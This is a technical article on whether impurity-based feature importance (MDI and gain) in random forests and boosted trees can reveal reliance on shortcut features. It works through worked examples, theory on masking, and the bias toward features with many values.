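# Impurity-based feature importance as a detector of shortcut reliance

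## Trees, forests and shortcut features

Impurity-based feature importance is a score that decision-tree software gives each feature, or input column. It measures how much the splits on that column helped sort the training cases by label, the outcome the model should predict. It is usually called mean decrease in impurity (MDI), and boosted trees have a close counterpart called gain importance. Analysts use these scores to see which columns a model depends on. Often they are looking for a shortcut, a column such as a hospital code or an IP address that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Whether the score can detect a shortcut depends on how trees grow and on what it means for a model to depend on one.

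### From one tree to many

A decision tree is a sequence of tests on feature values. Suppose a table holds 100 patients, 40 of whom have pneumonia. The algorithm starts with all 100 in one group, the root node, and tries every possible split on every column, which for a numeric column means every threshold between neighbouring values. For each split, it calculates the impurity of the two resulting groups, a measure of how mixed their labels are that is zero when all cases in a group share one label. Suppose the split "oxygen saturation below 92 percent" puts 40 patients on one side, 32 of them ill, and 60 on the other, 8 of them ill. On average, these two groups are purer than the original group. If no other split does better, the algorithm keeps this one and repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or further splits stop helping. A group at the end of a branch is a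 leaf, and its majority label is the prediction for any new patient who reaches it.

The search is greedy, meaning it chooses the best split for the current node and never revises it. The number of possible splits on a column depends on its cardinality, the number of distinct values it takes. A numeric column with $K$ distinct values has $K-1$ thresholds. *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that an unordered category with $K$ values has $2^{K-1}-1$ possible divisions into two groups. A yes/no column therefore has one possible split, while a code for ten hospitals has 511.

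A single deep tree tends to fit noise in its training data, so a slightly different sample can produce a quite different tree. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) addressed this by growing many varied trees and taking a majority vote. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, made of $N$ random draws with replacement from the $N$ training cases, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random group of features for the split. With $M$ features in the table, Breiman tried groups of one and groups of $\log_2 M + 1$, rounded down, which gives six for his 60-feature sonar data. He did not prune the trees.

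The reason for all this randomness is a bound that Breiman proved on the forest's error rate:

$$PE^* \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for the wrong class with the most votes, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. Making the trees less correlated lowers the bound, as long as they stay accurate. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but the effect it describes is large. On the sonar data, the individual trees misclassified 31.7 percent of the cases they had not seen, while the forest misclassified 15.9 percent of its test cases.

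Restricting the candidate columns at each node also makes a forest spread its splits over many more columns than a single tree would. A node that draws six columns out of 60 will often miss the most predictive one and must then split on the best of the six. If it draws only one, it must split on that column.

In bootstrap sampling, the chance that all $N$ draws miss a given case is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37 percent, as $N$ grows; Breiman rounds this to one-third. The cases that a tree did not see are its out-of-bag sample. To estimate the forest's error, one counts, for each training case, only the votes of trees that did not see it, and compares the result with the true label. Breiman cites his own earlier evidence that this estimate is as accurate as a separate test set of the same size as the training set. But out-of-bag cases come from the same table as the rest,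 so if a hospital code predicts pneumonia in the cases that a tree saw, it will usually predict pneumonia in the others too. A good out-of-bag score is therefore evidence that the forest has not just memorised its training cases, but almost no evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts.

Boosting combines trees in sequence. The model starts from a constant prediction, and each new tree $h_m$ corrects the errors of the trees before it:

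$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the negative gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which predictions should move to reduce the training error. For squared error, this is proportional to the ordinary residual. The learning rate $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each tree's correction. According to the scikit-learn documentation, forests typically average deep trees that overfit individually, while boosting adds up shallow trees that underfit individually. Credit is also affected by how the trees are built, because a forest grows its trees independently, whereas a late tree in a boosted model works only on what the earlier trees left unexplained. The term "tree ensemble" covers both kinds of model.

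### What counts as a shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts comes from research on neural networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the classes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. This distinguishes shortcuts from overfitted rules, which already fail on new data from the same source.

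A well-known medical example of a shortcut comes from a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Every learning algorithm produces a decision rule, so the definition of a shortcut also applies to trees. In tabular data, the shortcut may be a single named column, so a score for each column seems like the right tool for finding it.

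Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define shortcuts more precisely, using one probability distribution for training and another for deployment. They divide the input into core features and spurious features, which are the shortcuts. Given the core features, the shortcuts carry additional information about the label in training but none in deployment.

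The word "given" excludes features that add no information beyond the others. Suppose that one hospital takes mostly old patients, who get pneumonia more often. The hospital code then predicts pneumonia, but it adds nothing once the patient's age is known, so it does not meet the definition. Now suppose that ambulances also preferentially take suspected pneumonia cases to that hospital. The code then helps predict pneumonia even among patients of the same age, and this extra information disappears in a region where ambulances follow another rule. Outside formal definitions, people also use "shortcut" for features whose relation to the label weakens or reverses in deployment, not only for those where it vanishes. On either usage, a column is a shortcut only relative to where the model is used. The same hospital code is a legitimate predictor for a model used only in the hospitals that supplied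 its training data, as long as their referral habits don't change.

The table below compares shortcuts with the other terms needed to discuss feature importance, using a model that predicts pneumonia at admission as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Its relation to the label holds both in training and in use | Oxygen saturation |
| Shortcut feature | It predicts the label in training but not, or not in the same way, in use | Hospital code |
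| Proxy feature | It stands in for another quantity with which it correlates | Postcode, for income |
| Noise feature | It is statistically independent of the label | Randomly assigned record number |
| Leakage | Information about the label that would not be available at prediction time | Antibiotic prescription written after the diagnosis |

A postcode can be both a proxy and a shortcut, because "proxy" describes what a column stands for and "shortcut" describes what happens to its predictive value in other settings. Proxies also make it hard to remove a model's dependence on an attribute by deleting a column. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men, where removing applicants' names would not have helped because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

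An ID is noise only if it was assigned without regard to anything related to the outcome. HWR Berlin's *Variable Importance in Random Forests* uses the passenger ID in the Titanic survival data as an example of an uninformative column. A patient record number, however, encodes the hospital if each hospital numbers its patients from its own block.

Like a shortcut, leakage makes a model score well in testing and fail in use. Here the model fails simply because nobody has written the prescription yet at admission. The way researchers split the data can also cause leakage. In the field that Tanaka and colleagues study, researchers often put variants of the same mathematical function in both the training and the test set. Tanaka and colleagues report Petelin and Cenikj's criticism that the resulting score measures how well a model recognises the function.

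### Presence, use and harm

"Does the model depend on a shortcut?" combines three questions: whether the data contain a predictive shortcut, whether this trained model uses it, and whether that use will do harm after a shift, when the deployment data differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues similarly separate the shortcut opportunities in a dataset, the decision rule a model learns, and how that rule generalises.

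Whether a feature is predictive, whether a model uses it, and whether that use does harm are separate questions. A table may contain a predictive hospital code that a particular tree never splits on, because oxygen saturation gives a purer split every time. Another model may split on the code in every tree and do no harm for years, because nothing about the hospitals changes. A model's use of a feature is called reliance, meaning the degree to which the trained model's predictions change when the feature's values change. Reliance is a property of one trained model, so two forests grown from the same table can differ in it.

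One of Tanaka and colleagues' experiments gives evidence about the presence, use and harm of shortcuts together. The task was to predict, from 59 numerical features of an optimisation problem, how often one search algorithm would beat another on it. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not how much better one is than another. The researchers stretched the scale of the test problems with random increasing functions and reran the algorithms. The ranking and the correct answers stayed the same, but some of the 59 features changed. A model that used all the features reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average). A comparison model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both.

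The full model therefore used extra predictive information in the data, since its performance collapsed although the correct answers had not changed. Using it also did harm, because the full model's 0.23 is worse than the 0.45 that the restricted model achieved with less information. It is harder to tell how much of the 0.85 came from the shortcut. Features that Tanaka and colleagues calculated from ranks, which stretching cannot alter either, reached 0.66 on both sets of problems. Some of the full model's lead over 0.45 may therefore have come from legitimate information that the restricted model lacked.

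### True to the data, true to the model

Methods for explaining models differ in whether they measure the presence of information in a feature or the model's use of that feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) worked out this difference for Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature joins the set of known ones, taken over all orders of joining. At each step, the calculation has to fill in the features that are still unknown. The observational version uses values that fit the known features, which preserves correlations, while the interventional version chooses values regardless of the known features.

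The choice between interventional and observational values can determine whether a feature gets any credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, with age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs, but not body mass index. For a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average, so body mass index got zero. Its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model uses.

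Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what moved the bank's model. Using data from a lending site, Chen and colleagues set applicants' features to the average in order of importance, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the test measured success by the model's own output. A biologist looking for genes that affect drug response cares little about any one model. For this case, Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features out of each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more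 of the 40. Recent papers still use the distinction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two versions on US census data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that has no access to the model and so can only give explanations that are true to the data.

An explanation true to the data may flag a hospital code that the model ignores, which describes the dataset but misleads an analyst looking for shortcuts in the model. An explanation true to the model assigns no importance to a gender column that was removed before training, even if gender still influences predictions through college names. Chen and colleagues suggest the observational version as one way to find such hidden dependence. Neither explanation can determine the harm after a distribution shift, because that also depends on the deployment data.

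Preparing the observational values for the 1,000 genes took Chen and colleagues six hours on a laptop. Permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures the loss of accuracy, needs new predictions for every column. Impurity importance takes almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm already calculates the drop in impurity to choose each split, and the software only has to add up the drops by feature. Scikit-learn provides the result for every fitted random forest as `feature_importances_`, an array with one number per feature that sums to 1, and its standard gradient-boosting models have the same attribute. RDocumentation's *fastimp-methods*, the manual page for a random-forest package in R, calls the sum the "fast" method and notes that it often agrees with the package's full calculation. The sum depends on both the training labels and the splits of one trained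 ensemble, so it doesn't fit wholly on either side of the distinction that Chen and colleagues drew.

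## How the impurity score is calculated

A feature's impurity score is based on how much impurity drops at the splits that use that feature. The calculation therefore starts by measuring a node's impurity, which is how mixed its labels are.

### From one split to a score

Classification trees usually measure impurity with the Gini index or with entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the cases in node $t$ has label $k$, these are

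$$i_{\text{Gini}}(t) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2, \qquad i_{\text{entropy}}(t) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The Gini index is the probability that two random draws from the node, with replacement, have different labels. With two classes it equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one class, and it peaks at 0.5 when the classes are balanced. Entropy expresses the uncertainty about the label in bits, with a maximum of one bit for two classes. Scikit-learn uses the Gini index by default and offers entropy as an alternative. Regression trees, which predict a number, use the variance of the label:

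$$i_{\text{var}}(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i \in t}(y_i-\bar y_t)^2$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of cases in the node and $\bar y_t$ is their average label. For labels coded 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is half the Gini index, so switching between the two doesn't change any feature's share of the total.

A split $s$ sends a share $p_L$ of the node's cases to the left and $p_R$ to the right. The decrease in impurity is what remains after subtracting the weighted impurity of the two new nodes, a criterion that goes back to the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone:

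$$\Delta i(s,t) = i(t) - \sum_{c \in \{L,R\}} p_c\, i(t_c)$$

The sum covers the left node $t_L$ and the right node $t_R$. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 patients have pneumonia, so the Gini index is 0.48. The split on oxygen saturation produces a group of 40 patients, of whom 32 have pneumonia (Gini 0.320), and a group of 60, of whom 8 do (Gini 0.231). The weighted average is $0.4 \times 0.320 + 0.6 \times 0.231 = 0.267$, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.213. The same split lowers the entropy by 0.342 bits from the original 0.971.

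Breiman proposed adding up these decreases for each feature and averaging over the forest. In the notation of Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, the MDI of feature $X_m$ in a forest of $N_T$ trees is

$$\text{Imp}(X_m) = \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{T}\;\sum_{t \in T:\, v(s_t)=X_m} p(t)\,\Delta i(s_t,t)$$

The inner sum covers every node $t$ where the tree splits on $X_m$, and $p(t)$ is the share of the training cases that reach that node. The oxygen split at the root adds 0.213 to the feature's score. A split that reduced impurity by the same amount at a node with 10 of the 100 patients would add 0.021.

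The scores of all features in a tree add up to the impurity of the root minus the weighted average impurity of the leaves. The intermediate terms cancel because the impurity left after one split is the starting point for the splits below it. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) shows that, for regression, this total divided by the variance of the label equals the tree's $R^2$ on its training data. MDI therefore distributes a tree's fit to the training data among the features.

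Scikit-learn then divides the scores by their total. Its documentation, quoted in a Japanese blog post (フリーランチ食べたい's *scikit-learnのRandomForest.feature_importances_のコードを追う* (2018)), defines a feature's importance as the "(normalized) total reduction of the criterion" and gives "Gini importance" as another name for it. Each normalised score is a feature's share of the total reduction and doesn't indicate how large that total was. Even a forest trained on randomly assigned labels gets scores that sum to 1, so a score of 0.3 for a hospital code is hard to interpret without knowing how well the forest predicts.

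### Gain, split count and cover

Boosting libraries such as XGBoost offer several importance scores under similar names. Stack Abuse's *Get Feature Importance from XGBRegressor with XGBoost* gives the following definitions from the XGBoost documentation.

| Name in XGBoost | Value for each feature |
|---|---|
| `weight` | Number of splits on the feature across all trees |
| `gain` | Average gain per split on the feature |
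| `total_gain` | Sum of the gain over all splits on the feature |
| `cover` | Average coverage per split on the feature |
| `total_cover` | Sum of the coverage over all splits on the feature |

The gain of a split is the reduction in training loss that it achieves. XGBoost calculates it from $G$, the sum of the first derivatives of the loss over the cases in a node, and $H$, the sum of the second derivatives. Up to a constant factor, the gain is

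$$\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that shrinks the predictions of small leaves. For squared error and $\lambda=0$, this is proportional to the number of cases in the node times the decrease in the variance of the residuals. Total gain is then MDI calculated on whatever the earlier trees left unexplained. The coverage of a split is the sum $H$, which for squared error is simply the number of training cases that reach the node.

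The `gain` setting averages a feature's gain over its splits, whereas MDI adds it up, so the two are not counterparts. Suppose a model splits once on a hospital code, with a gain of 100, and 50 times on age, with a gain of 10 each time. The hospital code, a possible shortcut, ranks above age by average gain (100 to 10) but below it by total gain (100 to 500) and split count (1 to 50).

The default importance measure also varies. According to MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, `feature_importances_` in XGBoost's scikit-learn-style interface reports average gain, while the underlying model's `get_score` method reports the split count. The meaning of `feature_importances_` has also changed over time. An older answer on the XGBoost forum, under *What is the feature importance method for the Sklearn XGBoost?*, describes it as a feature's split count divided by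 the total for all features. LightGBM, another boosting library, reports the split count by default and total gain on request. A published importance chart for a boosted model is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the setting and library version.

### Two trees with the same predictions

This example shows how much the score can change while the model's predictions stay the same. The training set has 100 cases, 50 of them positive, and two binary features. The shortcut feature S agrees with the label in 90 percent of cases and the core feature C in 80 percent, and the two are independent given the label. Of the 50 positive cases, $50 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 36$ have both features equal to 1, and the other counts are calculated in the same way. A tree that splits on both features has four leaves.

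| S | C | Positive cases | Negative cases | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 1 | Positive |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | Positive |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | Negative |

The root has a Gini index of 0.5. If the tree splits on S first, each side has 50 cases, 45 of one class and 5 of the other, with a Gini index of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.180$. S is therefore credited with a drop of $0.500-0.180=0.320$. The tree then splits both sides on C, which produces two leaves with 37 cases each and a Gini index of 0.053, and two with 13 cases each and a Gini index of 0.426. The weighted average is 0.150, so C is credited with a drop of $0.180-0.150=0.030$.

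If the tree splits on C first, the impurity falls from 0.500 to $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.320$, so C gets a score of 0.180. The splits on S then reduce the impurity to the same 0.150, so S gets a score of 0.170. The table also shows the result of the same calculation with entropy.

| Impurity measure | First split | Score of S | Score of C | Shares of S and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | S | 0.320 | 0.030 | 91% and 9% |
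| Gini | C | 0.170 | 0.180 | 49% and 51% |
| Entropy | S | 0.531 | 0.105 | 84% and 16% |
| Entropy | C | 0.358 | 0.278 | 56% and 44% |

Both trees have the same four leaves, so they make the same prediction for every possible case, and that prediction always equals S. Yet the shortcut S receives 91 percent of the score in the first tree and only 49 percent in the second, where it ranks below C, which has no effect on the predicted class. The ranking also depends on the impurity measure, since S would rank first in the second tree if entropy were used.

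The predicted probabilities do depend on C, but they are also identical in the two trees. Among cases with S at 1, both trees give a 97 percent probability of a positive label if C is also 1 and 69 percent if it is not. Any measure of reliance that uses only the model's outputs must therefore give the same result for both trees, whereas MDI depends on the order in which a tree splits on the features. A split on either feature can remove the same portion of the impurity, about 0.150, and MDI assigns that reduction to the feature at the root.

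A tree whose root considers both features starts with S, because S gives the purer split. With two features, scikit-learn's default lets each node consider only one randomly chosen feature ($\sqrt{2}$, rounded down), so about half the trees in a forest start with S and half with C. Apart from small differences between bootstrap samples, the forest's scores are the averages of the two kinds of tree, 0.245 for S and 0.105 for C, or 70 and 30 percent. If every node considers both features, the shares become 91 and 9 percent. The predicted classes are the same either way.

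### What the score measures in ideal conditions

These averages are a special case of a theorem that Louppe and colleagues proved for totally randomised trees. Such a tree picks the feature for each node at random from those not yet used on the branch, without looking at the labels, and makes one branch for each value of the feature. It stops only when it has used every feature. For an infinite number of such trees, an infinite amount of data and $p$ categorical features, MDI with entropy is

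$$\text{Imp}(X_m)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}}\,\frac{1}{p-k}\sum_{B}I(X_m;Y\mid B)$$

The inner sum covers every set $B$ of $k$ other features. $I(X_m;Y\mid B)$ is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which $X_m$ reduces the uncertainty about the label $Y$ once the features in $B$ are known. With two features, the formula reduces to half the information a feature gives about $Y$ on its own plus half the information it gives once the other feature is known. The theorem also holds for the Gini index, with decreases in Gini impurity replacing the information terms, and then gives the example's values of 0.245 and 0.105.

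Under these conditions, the score has properties that would be useful in a detector. The scores of all features add up to the information the features jointly carry about the label. A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning it adds no information about the label whatever other features are known. Adding irrelevant features does not change the other scores. Irrelevance is a stricter condition than being a noise feature. For example, if the label records whether two fair coins landed on the same side, each coin is independent of the label, but together they determine it, so both get positive scores.

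Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, showed that this formula is a Shapley value. It divides the information that the features carry about the label, not a model's prediction. In the two-feature example, each of the two trees corresponds to one order of adding the features. The ideal MDI score contains no term for the model's output, so in this limit it is true to the data. It gives S 70 percent even though the majority vote relies on S alone.

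Sutera and colleagues also break the score down by training case, by adding up the drops in impurity along each case's path through each tree. The average over all cases is the ordinary MDI. A case's contribution can be negative, because a split can send the case to a more mixed node. In the tree that starts with S, the split on C contributes 0.127 for each of the 74 cases on which the two features agree and −0.246 for each of the other 26. These contributions average to the 0.030 that C received, so a small overall score can result from large effects in opposite directions.

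Sutera and colleagues compared these case-level scores with TreeSHAP, a method that calculates Shapley values for a tree model's predictions. They used six standard datasets and forests of 1,000 trees whose features were chosen at random. The average correlation ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, so MDI can evidently agree with a measure of what drives the predictions, at least for datasets such as irises, wines and handwritten digits. None of the experiments involved a planted shortcut or a comparison of models that relied on one to different degrees.

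Scornet's results concern trees that choose the best split, as ordinary trees do, but they require a simpler world. The label is a number and a sum of separate effects,

$$Y = \sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j(X^{(j)}) + \varepsilon$$

where the features are independent of one another and uniformly distributed, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. As the sample grows, the MDI of each feature in a deep but not fully grown tree approaches the variance of its effect, $\mathbb{V}[m_j(X^{(j)})]$. If the effects are linear with coefficients $\alpha_j$, the score approaches $\alpha_j^2/12$, so doubling a coefficient quadruples the score. Every tree gives the same answer in the limit, and more trees only reduce random variation. Permutation importance also targets the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. This is the most favourable case for reading MDI as reliance, because a well-fitted model has to use each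 feature in proportion to its effect.

The result fails when features interact. Scornet examined a label that is the product of the features plus noise. With two features and $Y = 4X^{(1)}X^{(2)}+\varepsilon$, the best first split is at the midpoint of either feature and lowers the variance by 0.25. Splitting both halves on the other feature lowers it by a further 0.3125. The four resulting cells are the same whichever feature comes first, but the second feature gets the higher score, whereas the first one did in the example with S and C. An early split therefore raises the score of a feature that overlaps with others and lowers the score of one whose effect depends on them. With correlated features, too, Scornet could determine only the sum of their scores, not how a given tree divides it.

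### Where ordinary forests depart from these conditions

Let $K$ be the number of candidate features that a forest compares at each node. When $K$ is greater than 1, a feature may never be used at some positions in the trees because the forest always chooses a slightly better one. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. Suppose $X_1$ determines the label and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$. Totally randomised trees ($K=1$) give them almost equal scores. With $K=2$ and no other features, every tree splits on $X_1$ at the root, which leaves no impurity for $X_2$ to reduce, so $X_2$ scores zero. Adding an irrelevant third feature makes the score of $X_2$ positive, because some trees then compare $X_2$ only with the irrelevant feature at the root and split on $X_2$.

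Louppe and colleagues measured masking on a seven-segment display, where the label is a digit from 0 to 9 and the features are the seven lights. These ten cases are the whole population, so there is no sampling error. With $K=1$ and 10,000 trees, the scores matched the formula to within 0.004 bits. Raising $K$ to 7 increased the lower-left light's score from 0.658 to 0.835 and reduced the lower-right light's from 0.221 to 0.120. The middle light dropped from third place to fourth. The total stayed at 3.321 bits, the entropy of ten equally likely digits, so masking only redistributed importance among the lights.

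According to Sutera and colleagues, two of the four properties that define a Shapley value still hold when $K$ is greater than 1. The scores add up to the total information, and irrelevant features get zero. But a feature can get a lower score for one label than for another even if it is more informative about the first label in every context. In their numerical example, a feature $X_1$ provides 0.091 bits about label $Y_1$ on its own and 0.269 bits given $X_2$. It provides less about label $Y_2$, with 0.002 bits on its own and 0.243 given $X_2$. With $K=2$, the tree for $Y_1$ splits on $X_1$ first, so $X_1$ scores 0.091, while the tree for $Y_2$ splits on it second, so it scores 0.243. Comparing a feature's scores in two models can therefore be misleading even with unlimited data.

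In the limit, a feature that adds information given all the others gets a positive score for every $K$. This is useful for finding shortcuts because a lone shortcut in the sense of Tanaka and colleagues meets the condition, since it adds information to the core features in the training data. However, the score may be arbitrarily small, and it is no longer guaranteed to be positive if a second column duplicates the shortcut.

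In his thesis, *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) attributes the defects in standard forests to masking, errors in estimating node impurity and the binary structure of trees. The default settings listed on scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* page show that a forest built with them usually has all three.

| Ideal condition | Default forest in scikit-learn | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
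| The tree picks the feature for each split at random | It takes the best split among $\sqrt{p}$ candidates | Strong features mask weaker ones |
| Each value of a feature gets its own branch | Every split has two branches | A tree can split on the same feature repeatedly, so cardinality affects its score |
| The data are unlimited | Each tree sees a finite bootstrap sample | Noise features get positive scores |
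| Trees stop while their nodes still hold many cases (Scornet) | Depth is unlimited and a leaf may hold one case | Scores include credit for fitting noise |

On the last condition, Scornet warns that nobody should ever interpret MDI from a fully grown tree. In a regression tree with one case per leaf, the scores add up to the entire variance of the label, including the noise that no feature can predict. Scornet's proofs do not cover classification, but the same arithmetic applies, because a classification tree with pure leaves also distributes all of the root's impurity among the features.

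Growing more trees makes the scores more stable from run to run but corrects none of these departures. More data improves the impurity estimates in large nodes, but trees of unlimited depth keep splitting until the nodes are small again. Masking persists even with infinite data. Setting $K=1$ removes masking, but Louppe and colleagues still prefer guided splits when samples are limited, because the forest then cannot explore every combination of features and does better to focus on the promising ones.

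## Why features with many values score too high

With unlimited data, a feature that is irrelevant in every context scores zero. In a finite sample, almost any split on a noise feature lowers the impurity slightly, because the two groups rarely have exactly the same share of positive labels. Tree training picks the split with the largest drop, so a feature with many possible splits has more chances to produce a large drop by luck. Record numbers and timestamps can have thousands of possible splits, while a flag for one hospital or one type of scanner has only one.

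### One cut against many

The number of cuts available at a node varies greatly between columns. A binary column has one, a categorical column for ten hospitals has 511, and one for twenty hospitals has 524,287. A continuous column has up to $n-1$ cuts in a node with $n$ cases.

The value of these extra cuts can be calculated for a label with two classes. Suppose that a share $p$ of the node's $N$ cases is positive, and that a split creates two groups with shares $p_L$ and $p_R$ of the cases, of which $q_L$ and $q_R$ are positive. The decrease in the Gini index then simplifies to

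$$\Delta i = 2\,p_L\,p_R\,(q_L-q_R)^2 = 2p(1-p)\,\frac{\chi^2}{N}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square statistic, the standard measure of whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. In the earlier example with 100 patients, the split on oxygen saturation has a $\chi^2$ of 44.4, which gives the familiar drop of $0.48 \times 44.4/100 = 0.213$.

A binary noise feature allows only one cut, and the $\chi^2$ of that cut has a known distribution in large samples, with a median of 0.45. With 100 cases and balanced labels, the median drop is therefore $0.5 \times 0.45/100$, or about 0.002. If another noise feature has 20 independent cuts and the tree uses the best one, the median $\chi^2$ rises to 4.5, the value that a single cut stays below with probability $0.5^{1/20} = 0.966$. The median drop is then about 0.022, ten times as large. When the tree chooses between these two features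 at a node, it picks the binary one only once in 21 times, although neither contains any information.

Neighbouring thresholds on a continuous column put only one case on a different side, so 99 thresholds give far fewer than 99 independent chances of a high score by luck. The table shows approximate values for 100 cases with balanced labels.

| Noise feature | Possible cuts | Median drop from the best cut |
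|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0.002 |
| Continuous, all values different | 99 | About 0.02 |
| Unordered, ten equally common values | 511 | About 0.03 |

The 99 thresholds therefore give the search about as many chances to fit noise as 20 independent cuts would. The 511 ways to divide ten hospitals into two groups overlap even more. The best division always puts the hospitals with the highest pneumonia rates on one side, so the search is equivalent to sorting the hospitals by their rate in the training data and trying nine cuts. But because the labels determine the order, this search fits noise better than trying nine thresholds in an order fixed beforehand.

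Some of the bias would remain even if the tree didn't search for the best cut. If it made a separate branch for each of $k$ values, the same identity would hold, and $\chi^2$ would average about $k-1$ for a noise feature. The average drop in impurity would be about 0.005 for a feature with two values and 0.045 for one with ten. Choosing the features at random therefore does not make noise features score equally.

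More data does not solve the problem either. MDI weights each drop in impurity by the node's share of the training cases, $N_t/N$, and the drop is proportional to $\chi^2/N_t$. The node size $N_t$ cancels, so a lucky split in a node of 20 cases adds as much to the score as an equally lucky split at the root. Each lucky split adds less as $N$ grows, but a fully grown tree on noisy labels also makes more splits, roughly in proportion to $N$, so their total contribution stays roughly the same.

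### An old problem in decision trees

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone already noted the preference for features with many categories in their 1984 book. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described ID3, an algorithm that makes one branch per value and chooses features by information gain, the decrease in entropy. Under this rule, a column with a unique value for each case always looks perfect, because every branch holds one case and is pure. Quinlan's remedy was the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself:

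$$\text{gain ratio} = \frac{\Delta i_{\text{entropy}}}{-\sum_j w_j \log_2 w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of the cases that go to branch $j$. For the 100 patients, a unique record number has a gain of 0.971 bits, compared with 0.342 for the split on oxygen saturation. But the record number spreads the patients over 100 branches, so we divide its gain by $\log_2 100 = 6.64$, which gives a ratio of 0.146. The oxygen split has a higher ratio, 0.352.

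The gain ratio handles this extreme case but does not remove the bias. *Bias in Information-Based Measures in Decision Tree Induction* (White and Liu, 1994) found in simulations that information gain, the gain ratio and a distance measure proposed in 1991 all favoured features with many values. White and Liu preferred methods based on the chi-square distribution, which take the number of values into account. For example, a $\chi^2$ of 9 is strong evidence of a difference between two groups, but it is the average result for ten groups that differ only by chance. *Classification Trees with Unbiased Multiway Splits* (Kim and Loh, 2001) developed this approach into a tree algorithm that chooses the feature with a significance test before looking for the cut.

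Standard random forests still choose the feature and the cut together, and MDI adds up the impurity decreases that this search maximises.

### Noise features in a forest

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that the bias carries over to forests. Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a binary label and five independent features: one continuous, and four unordered categorical with 2, 4, 10 and 20 values. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times with the R package randomForest, which implements Breiman's original method.

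In one set of simulations, all five features were noise, so an unbiased score would be about the same for each. But the average MDI was much higher for the continuous feature and the categorical features with many values. The number of splits on each feature, which XGBoost reports as `weight`, was biased in the same direction, though less strongly.

In another set, only the binary feature was informative. At the strongest setting, 30 percent of the cases with one value and 70 percent of those with the other had a positive label. Even so, the average MDI did not single out the binary feature, whose score was only slightly higher than when it was noise. The formula above helps explain this, since a gap of 40 percentage points between two equal groups lowers the Gini index by only $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$, out of an initial 0.5. Because the trees were unpruned, they also removed most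 of the remaining 0.42, and much of that reduction counted toward the noise features' scores.

The forests contained the information that MDI missed. In the same setting, permutation importance ranked the binary feature first in 93 to 96 percent of runs, depending on whether it was scaled by its standard error. In the setting with the weakest signal, where the positive rates were 45 and 55 percent, this fell to between 19 and 24 percent, about the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five features at random.

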